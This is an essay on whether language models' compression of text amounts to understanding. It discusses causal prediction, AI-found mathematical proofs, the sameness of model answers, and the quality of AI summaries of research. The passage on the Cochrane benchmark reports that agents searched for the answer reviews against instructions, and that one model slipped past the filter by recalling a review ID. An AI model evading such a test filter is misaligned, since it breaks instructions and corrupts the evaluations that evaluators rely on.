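Reinforcement learning can create abilities, as it did with AlphaZero's chess. For language models, the distinction between creating an ability and drawing out an existing one is partly a matter of degree. A pretrained model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so in a sense it can already produce every proof. But it seems odd to credit pretraining with a proof so improbable that nobody would see it without further training or a search. Both experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, and developers now put far more effort into reinforcement learning, so Yue and colleagues' result may reflect an early stage of its use.

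### Predicting without knowing causes

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model understands how things work, because a model can sometimes predict well without knowing what causes what. Someone can likewise predict rain from a falling barometer without knowing that pushing the needle down wouldn't cause it.

Suppose the barometer is low on 30% of days, and it rains on 80% of these days and on 10% of the others. To record a rainy day with a low barometer, one program could encode the barometer first and the rain second, which takes −log₂ 0.3 − log₂ 0.8, or about 2.06 bits. Another could encode the rain first. It rains on 31% of days, and the barometer is low on about 77% of those, so this takes −log₂ 0.31 − log₂ 0.77, again about 2.06 bits. The two programs give every possible day the same probability, so they compress such data equally well, however much of it there is. Only the second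 question, what happens if someone pushes the needle, would show whether a person knows the cause.

Language models learn from more than such tables. People write about experiments, repairs and accidents, and a model that predicts their reports may learn what causes what. So a model with a low loss may grasp causes well, but the low loss doesn't guarantee it, and we need tests that go beyond the task the model was trained on.

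Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions of planets' positions in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to state the force acting on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force is proportional to both masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, should have learned this related task quickly.

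The network's predicted forces were badly wrong. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted them, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and one contained a sine inside another sine. The information was available in principle, since three successive positions are enough to estimate a planet's acceleration, but the network could predict the planet's next position without working out the force.

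A defender could fairly object that the result doesn't show a complete absence of understanding. Kepler couldn't have stated the force either, but his laws predict orbits very well, and few people would deny that he understood something about them. However, Kepler had one set of laws for all the planets, whereas the changing formulas suggest that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases.

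Vafa and colleagues' experiment with the board game Othello helps explain how this can happen. They trained models to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour, but their legal next moves tended to match those on the true board. The models treated positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is a sensible simplification for a network that will still have access to the whole list of moves on its next turn, but it loses some information about the board, which a player would consider central to the game.

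These networks were small and were trained only on orbits or Othello, whereas large language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues therefore tried the force task on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving them some of the true values as examples. The formulas that best fitted the models' answers weren't Newton's law either, although all three models could surely have stated it. But these models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are much better at physics and mathematics, so I wouldn't assume they would fail in the same way.

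### The same output from different networks

In the orbit experiment, a second task exposed the difference between predicting well and having a general law. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead looked inside the networks. It used tiny networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. The researchers could therefore display the activity of every unit as a picture too.

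Kumar and colleagues compared neural networks that produced the same images (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) but were made in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose pictures they like and the site produces random variations of them, over many generations. The others had the same design, but the researchers used the standard training method for neural networks to make them reproduce the Picbreeder images. The outputs were practically identical, but the networks' internal structure differed. In the Picbreeder network for the skull, the units showed clean, symmetrical parts of a face, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The units of the trained network showed a jumble of patches, and changing its weights distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

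Kumar and colleagues call the disordered kind a "fractured entangled representation", because the network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces and mixes it with others. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it would hurt their ability to generalise, learn new things and be creative, but this is still a hypothesis. A language model has to predict trillions of tokens, so it is under much more pressure to reuse what it has learned than a network that draws one picture and never has to handle a new case. The Picbreeder networks also developed gradually, guided by people who cared about faces and butterflies, and it isn't clear how much of their order came from that.

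The experiment still shows that loss can't always reveal how a system represents its subject, since the two kinds of network make the same predictions. Description length, L(M) + L(D|M), might distinguish them. The second term is the same for both networks, but the first could be smaller for the Picbreeder skull, because a network that represents symmetry once doesn't need separate weights for each half of the face. A defender of compression can therefore say that the trained network compresses worse in the full sense. But this reply gives up the practical advantage of loss, that anyone with the model can measure it.

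### Efficient categories and human ones

People don't seem to compress as much as they could. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and models sort words into categories such as birds and furniture. The human data came from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. For the models, they took the internal representation of each word and grouped similar representations using k-means, a standard algorithm. They tested more than 40 language models, from Google's BERT (2018) to open models of the mid-2020s.

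Their score, where lower is better, adds the number of bits needed to say which category an item belongs to and a measure of how much the items within a category differ. Putting everything in one category takes no bits but loses every distinction between items. Giving each of the 1,049 items its own category keeps every distinction but takes about 10 bits per item, whereas 34 categories of equal size would need about 5.

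The models' groups roughly matched the human categories and had better scores, so by this measure the models compress more efficiently than people do. But they captured finer distinctions poorly. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the distances between words inside the models reflected such judgments only weakly. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose meaning as a result, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because they need the extra detail. BERT matched the human categories better than some much larger models that are far more capable at most tasks, so a close match to human categories is clearly not the same as ability.

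The method accounts for some of the models' advantage. K-means is designed to minimise the differences within each group, and the score penalises those differences, so its groups should score better than categories that people developed for other purposes. The finding about typical and untypical birds doesn't have this problem.

Conklin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026). They used the information bottleneck, a theory of how to keep only the useful part of some data. If X is the text so far, Y is what comes next and Z is the model's internal representation, the ideal representation makes

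I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

as small as possible. Here I stands for the information that one thing carries about another, and β sets how much a bit of useful information is worth. A good representation therefore forgets whatever in the earlier text doesn't help to predict the rest. Conklin and colleagues found that pretraining brings models close to the theoretical limit. Across different families of open models, the ones that were closer to it tended to do better on a wide range of benchmarks.

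The two results can be reconciled because Conklin and colleagues count information as useful if it helps to predict text, whereas Shani and colleagues compare the models with distinctions that people make for many reasons. A model could be almost perfectly compressed for predicting text and still treat a penguin as just another bird, if the difference seldom affects the next few words. The link with benchmarks is further evidence that models that compress better are more able, but showing whether they grasp causes would take a test more like the one with planetary forces.

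## Whether language models have produced new ideas

Benchmark questions already have answers, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can come up with something nobody has thought of. Open problems are a better test of the objection that creative work needs something compression can't supply. AI systems solved many open problems in 2026. For one of them, the unit distance problem, nine mathematicians traced where the ideas in the model's solution came from, so we can see in some detail what the model added.

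### Eighty years of square grids

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all of those distances 1, which gives about 8n pairs.

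Erdős reached about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by choosing better numbers than 65 as n grows. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero, this grows barely faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Most experts agreed, although the best proof in that direction, from 1984, only ruled out exponents above 4/3.

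OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ above zero refutes Erdős's conjecture, although the gain here is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100.

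OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a program for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof.

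### How the construction works

Erdős's grid is easier to extend if we treat its points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both are at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of choices, so including 17 gives 32 points at distance √1,105. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the distances get longer and the grid needs more points to contain them, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

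The model instead fixed the primes and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with roots of a polynomial, and its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. For example, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of higher degree, a single prime breaks into many pairs of factors. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one prime, such as 101, which breaks into f pairs in a field of degree 2f. Taking one factor from each pair gives 2^f choices without any larger primes.

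The number of points, n, also grows exponentially with f, but the number of neighbours per point can still grow as a fixed power of n. Suppose a field gave 1,000^f points, each with 2^f others at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point would have about n^0.1 neighbours. The real power is much smaller. In the simplified proof, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows as n to a power that exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38.

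Numbers in such a field have f complex coordinates, so the points start out in a space of many dimensions. In the fields used in the proof, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point moves it by one unit in every coordinate, so a point well inside a bounded region stays inside it. Keeping just one coordinate of each point then places all the points in the plane and preserves the unit distances.

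The plan fails if the field's numbers are spread too thinly, or if too many combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number. The model therefore needed an endless sequence of fields of increasing degree in which both losses stay small enough. Number theorists already knew of such sequences, called infinite class field towers.

### New and borrowed ideas

Most of the ingredients have a history, which Alon and colleagues trace.

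| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Using a grid of whole numbers in a number system | Erdős's construction of 1946 |
| Sorting products of primes into classes to find numbers of size 1 | Close to an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh recorded, though they needed one number and not many |
| Endless towers of fields with controlled losses | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Towers in which chosen primes also split fully | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, in a stronger form than the model used |
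| Taking grids of points from such towers | Lenstra and others, for error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
| Fixing the primes and letting the degree grow, for a problem in the plane | New |

Sawin explains why the last step was hard to see. If you replace Erdős's number system with another fixed field and let the primes grow, the main term of the count stays the same, so the calculation gives no reason to think that the field matters, let alone that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary", because so many choices have to be balanced at once.

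Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes the experts who wrote about the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one, and says nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. Thomas Bloom makes a similar point by listing four things a person would have needed, a combination few people would have had: time to work on the conjecture, a serious wish to disprove it, faith in other number fields, and enough class field theory to complete the proof.

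Timothy Gowers proposes a rough measure of how hard such a proof is to find, called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It is the length of the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof. Experts could find a k-bit hint themselves by trying all 2^k strings of that length, so Gowers adjusts the measure to something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hint is known. One hint here is to look for a counterexample. That takes a single bit, but Gowers would count it as more because so few people expected a counterexample to exist. Another hint, from Sawin, is to let the degree increase while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and considerably shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem.

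This is a description length in which the experts' knowledge takes the place of the model. If Gowers's guess is right, the proof added only a modest number of bits to what mathematicians collectively knew, but nobody had found those bits in 80 years. The formula also suggests that machines have an advantage in longer searches. Finding a hint ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as much searching, which would be too much for a person but might be feasible for a computer with enough computing power.

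It is harder to tell whether the ideas were new to the model. Wood notes that the model's paper doesn't properly cite earlier work on closely related ideas. If a person left out those references, mathematicians would assume she hadn't read them. But the model is in some sense familiar with all of that work, and Victor Wang thinks its written reasoning probably shows that it drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's papers.

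### A 1,147-page proof and a search for curves

Credit became a bigger problem with Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954. But nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks, and gave it to a committee of five physicists to check.

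A computer can confirm that a proof written in Lean is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem means what it should. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the earlier work the construction rests on "is not properly credited".

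The theorem is new, but because credits are missing, it is hard to tell how many of its ideas are new. Experts could trace the ideas in the unit distance proof quickly, in part because the argument fits in a few pages. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long. Some testers now assess how well models credit their sources. For the First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees reviewed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems and scored attribution separately from correctness and exposition.

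The elliptic-curve records are at the other end of the range, because the source of their main idea is clear. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), and the tangent there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating steps like this generates infinitely many more points. The rank of a curve is, roughly, how many independent starting points you need to generate all the points with fractional coordinates. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

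Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one in the next 18 years. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and then 31 within a few days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they used a fairly simple prompt, though both know the field well. AI-assisted searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32.

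All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella, who keeps the list of records, says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that a human constructed the essential geometric object two decades ago. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li (2026), in *Rank ≥ 32*, give one of the rank-32 curves in full. The curve's two main coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, and there are about 10^177 pairs of numbers of those lengths. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the geometric object, before the search began.

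Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, which is closer to a new idea than finding another curve would be. But there has been no progress on the larger question. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected someone with an unpublished general method to set a new record every week, but he has seen no sign that anyone has such a method.

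### How alike ordinary answers are

These discoveries are selected successes. As Wood points out, the unit distance result doesn't show how often models have offered wrong proofs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give a less selective picture by studying requests that have many good answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. For the main comparison, they gave each model 100 of these requests, 50 times each, with settings that allow plenty of variation. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

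When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between about 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

One explanation for the models' similar answers is that developers train them to compress much the same text, and sampling from them mostly produces what is common in that text. But Jiang and colleagues tested finished chat models, so post-training may have caused much of the sameness. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's answers. People also compare time to a river, so the figures would be more informative alongside the same measure for human writers. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give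 more varied answers.

The study conflicts with the discoveries less than it might seem to, because in mathematics a model can test an unusual idea and try another if it fails. A request for a metaphor comes with no such test, so little prevents the model from stopping at the first good answer.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual training method limits invention. One of their tasks resembles an invented family tree. Each training example names two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to produce correct trios that weren't in the training examples. The sensible approach is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But the parent comes last in the text, and during training the model can identify it from the two siblings already given, so training does little to teach the model to plan.

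Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by the share of its outputs that were correct, different from one another and absent from the training data. Models trained to predict several tokens at once generally scored higher than models trained to predict one at a time, and they copied less. This held for a model with 2 billion weights and for much smaller ones. The researchers also found that attaching a random string to each input produced variety at least as well as the usual method of adding randomness to the choice of each token.

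The result is stronger evidence against a training method than against prediction. The probability of a trio is the probability of the first sibling, times that of the second given the first, times that of the parent given both. A model that learned all three probabilities exactly would invent new trios as reliably as any model that plans ahead. So a defender of compression can say that the weaker models had compressed the family tree badly. A critic can reply that developers have mostly relied on this training method, and that a low average loss may hide the failure because the last token of each trio is easy to predict. The tasks are much simpler than anything a person would call creative, and large models also go through reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how far the finding extends to them.

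### What the discoveries owe to compression

The unit distance proof came from a system with pretraining, post-training and long reasoning. It shows that such a system can produce a new result, but not which part was responsible. Because of this attribution problem, the two sides can interpret the same proof quite differently.

A defender of compression would start with the table of borrowed ideas. The proof combines discrete geometry with a part of number theory that few geometers know, and a model would learn both in pretraining. If compressing the literature well means finding structure that different fields share, we would expect a proof of this kind. The model also had no separate proof-search program, and there are far too many possible arguments to search without good proposals. Recall alone is a poor explanation for recent successes. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with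 the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems from a single prompt each. Those were well-defined calculations, though, so the result shows that a model can handle new cases, not that it has new ideas.

A critic would point to how the model searched for an answer. Shankar read its reasoning and says it moved quickly through a vast array of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Most of the reasoning went into trying to build a counterexample, although the literature generally took the conjecture to be true. A system that only continued text as mathematicians would have written it should have spent more effort looking for a proof. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so it could have taught the model to persist with ideas that people dismiss. But this is only a plausible guess, because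 the model could also have learned to look for counterexamples from its training text, which contains many surprising ones, including several to other conjectures of Erdős.

Separating these readings would require varying one part of the system at a time. One comparison would give several pretrained models with different losses the same post-training and computing power, then test them on problems that people solved only after the training data ended. If the new ideas come mainly from compression, the success rate should climb steeply as loss falls. A second comparison would start from one pretrained model and vary the reinforcement learning and the length of the search. If the pretrained model almost never reached the key idea, however many attempts it had, the critic would have the better case.

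Surprisal offers a common scale for both comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak pretrained model gave the key idea a probability of 2^−60, a better one gave it 2^−40, and post-training raised that to 2^−10. A search of about a thousand attempts would then usually find it. Better compression would have contributed 20 bits, post-training 30 and search the last 10. Real figures would be hard to obtain, since a model can express one idea in many ways. Researchers could get round this, as Gowers's hints suggest, by breaking a proof into a few steps and estimating how often each model takes the next one when it already has the others.

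Researchers have made parts of these comparisons. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation, which varies the search but not the pretraining. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on a problem together and pass on partial results, objections and failed attempts. Without internet access, the system produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration, with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. Evidently, models from more than one company can reach the idea with enough organised search. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when they chose it, and they changed the model and the search together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

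## How well language models summarise and explain experts' findings

It is easier to test whether a model can explain someone else's idea than whether it can come up with a new one. The researchers who did the work can say whether a summary is right, and nobody has to settle whose idea it was. A model may have learned to summarise without grasping the subject, so a good summary may not mean that it can handle new cases, though people treat it as a sign of that. Looking at where its summaries go wrong is therefore more informative than giving them an overall mark.

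### What experts think of the summaries

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, asked ten specialists to write 200 to 300 words each on a clinical question. Three language models answered the same ten questions, working from abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then marked the four answers to each of five questions, without knowing which answer came from a colleague. These are the average marks out of 10:

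| | Specialist | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Anthropic's Sonnet scored almost the same as the specialists on correctness. The gap in usefulness was larger, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The markers preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 comparisons, about twice as often as expected by chance, and correctly identified it in 32. They valued medication doses, clinical judgment and the combining of several sources, among other things. So a model can report each finding correctly and still be worse than a specialist at combining them for a doctor. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models had only abstracts, while the specialists could draw on full papers and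 their experience with patients.

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* tested a newer system, which did better. Experts gave summaries by GPT-5 Deep Research an average score of 8.06 and those by human researchers 7.97. But the experts barely agreed with one another about which summaries were good (0.06 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the similar averages are weak evidence that the summaries were equally good. The only difference the experts detected was between these summaries and those from a faster setting of the same product, which were less than a third as long.

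Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand asked more detailed questions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Three experts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models each filled in the same questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer, where the evidence conflicts. Adding GPT-5 or its small version, GPT-5 Nano, to the group of experts made no detectable difference to the group's average agreement. The Gemini models too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

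This is a lenient way to compare a model with experts. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half the pairs in the new average compare experts only with each other. If all three experts choose one answer and the model chooses another, the group's agreement is still 50%.

The models were weakest at judging a study's methods and at noticing when a paper contradicted itself, though the researchers couldn't compare the models' error rate on these tasks with the experts'. Both tasks require relating one part of a paper to another, whereas finding the sample size only requires finding the right sentence. If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, the weak results matter more than the strong ones for judging whether the models understand.

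### Faithful summaries without any grasp

A program can produce a completely faithful summary without understanding anything. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 summarising programs on 1,000 abstracts, using the highlights written by the papers' authors as the standard. Some of the programs used decades-old methods that count words and copy out the sentences that seem most important. These programs scored highest on the automatic measures of factual accuracy, because copying can't introduce misstatements, but they did badly on most other measures.

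Medium-sized models from Mistral ranked highest overall, above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Eight experts, who didn't know which program had written each summary, gave two of the Mistral models about 4.1 out of 5 for relevance and 4.6 for consistency with the abstract. GPT-5 is far better at hard problems, so skill at short summaries doesn't seem closely related to general ability. However, the ranking favours summaries that resemble the authors' highlights, and the experts didn't mark GPT-5 or Claude.

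Measures of faithfulness can also underrate summaries written by people. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 89% of the facts in AI summaries of cancer papers matched the title and abstract, compared with 62% for plain-language summaries by people. They suspect that the human writers added background to help lay readers. A fact from elsewhere in the paper would also have counted as a mismatch. The two sets of summaries also covered different papers, so the gap is weak evidence of who understood the research better.

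### Conclusions that a model can look up

Doctors often need the conclusion of a whole body of research, not of one paper. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes such conclusions as single paragraphs, each based on anywhere from a few studies to hundreds. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung calls them "compressed decision-making tools". In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions. AI agents searched the web for evidence and wrote their own conclusions, and a language model compared these with Cochrane's, fact by fact.

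The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it doesn't contradict. Recall is the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the agent also gives. For example, if an agent states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also gives half of the facts in the experts' conclusion, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.52.

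The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored only 0.337 in what Jung and colleagues call a clean room, where software removed the Cochrane reviews from the search results. Without this filter, every system scored between 0.02 and 0.17 higher. Agents had searched for the published reviews despite instructions not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past the filter by recalling a review's identification number and using it to fetch the text from another database.

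The low scores partly reflect strict marking, which counts a true and useful statement against an agent if the review doesn't mention it. The filter also removes some legitimate sources along with the answers. When two medical experts checked the judgments behind the precision score, they agreed only 69% of the time. It would help to know how a second team of reviewers would score on the same questions. Contradictions are harder to blame on strict marking. Jung reports that 50.8% of the conclusions from OpenEvidence, a tool marketed to doctors, contained at least one claim that contradicted the Cochrane review. OpenEvidence could have retrieved the review, so finding the evidence wasn't the only problem.

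### Claims that grow in the summary

A summary can also go wrong by claiming slightly too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

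- leaving out how many people it covers, so that a result about the participants in a trial becomes a result about patients in general
- moving it from the past tense to the present
- turning a description into a recommendation

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives a typical example, in which "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". The second version is shorter because it drops the three words that limited the claim, "in this study".

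The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, that contained a broad conclusion. For the last column, Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
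| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model except Claude, and almost doubled the odds of one overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. If the instruction also made the summaries longer, each one would have had more chances to include a broad claim.

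People did much better than the models at summarising full articles. Summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which medical experts summarise new research for doctors, were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the digest's. The digest's writers are specialists addressing other specialists, so a university press office might have done less well.

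Broader claims aren't always wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified them. The models may also have understood the limits of the studies. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and when Peters and Chin-Yee turned the randomness off, the odds of a broad conclusion fell by 76%. If changing a setting restores the qualifications, the model had probably registered them. Leaving them out then looks more like a habit of style than a failure of understanding, and perhaps post-training encouraged it because people rate confident answers more highly. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

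### Choosing the steps that matter

Summarising an argument well requires knowing which steps matter most. Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025), in *ProofTeller*, tested whether language models can do this, using proofs that a computer had already generated and verified so that the models didn't have to construct them. The proofs classified types of cell, determined which diets a recipe suits, or showed that a drone was in danger. Nine models had to pick out the key steps, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as the drone's pilot. Two graduate students did the same tasks for comparison.

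Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far back from the conclusion each chosen step was, as a fraction of the longest chain of steps in the proof. The conclusion scores 0 and the starting point furthest from it scores 1. If the longest chain has ten links, choosing steps two and six links back gives an average of 0.4. The students' choices averaged about 0.4 and were spread throughout the proofs. Most of the models consistently chose steps much closer to the conclusion.

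The last steps of a proof are often the least informative. One proof concerned a line of cells used to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Its last steps used a general category in place of "glioblastoma", and a language model given the whole proof wrote that the cells were immortal "cancer models". A model given only the starting facts mentioned glioblastoma, and four of the people who compared the two messages rated the second much better.

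That comparison comes from a 2026 extension, in which Jobanputra and colleagues asked seven experts whether models explain better with the full proof or with only its starting facts. In biology, the starting facts gave the better message in 45% of cases and the full proof in 17.5%. For drones, the full proof was better in 82.5% of cases, because the starting facts were mostly raw positions and speeds. So the models could use the intermediate steps when those steps contained information a pilot would want.

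In the original human study, five people rated the summaries. The students averaged 4.80 for faithfulness and the best models 4.00. For coverage, the students averaged 4.80 and the best models 4.63, so the models left out little but distorted more. The raters found explanations based on steps near the conclusion less suitable for their readers.

Jobanputra and colleagues think the models' choices suggest a lack of holistic understanding. They may be right, but the last steps of a proof lead most directly to its conclusion, so choosing them is a defensible reading of the task. Two students are also a weak baseline. The nine models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the result may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

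### Defining a concept and using it

Even a flawless explanation may be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Mancoridis and colleagues object that exams catch the mistakes people make, but not necessarily the ones models make. In the precise version of this objection, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. For haikus, f* gives 1 to a real haiku or an accurate definition, and 0 to a limerick.

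A keystone is a smallest set of questions that separates f* from every mistaken interpretation a person might have. Anyone who answers all of them correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its f agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs somewhere else. (Potemkin villages were facades built to look like real settlements.)

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

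| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a piece missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets half of them wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. They left the other two rates as they were.

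In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to fill in a poem, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

They also asked models to invent questions, answer them, and mark the answers. Claude, for instance, wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, because the two share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marked it wrong. Across nine models, the marking was inconsistent in about 31% of cases, or 0.62 after doubling.

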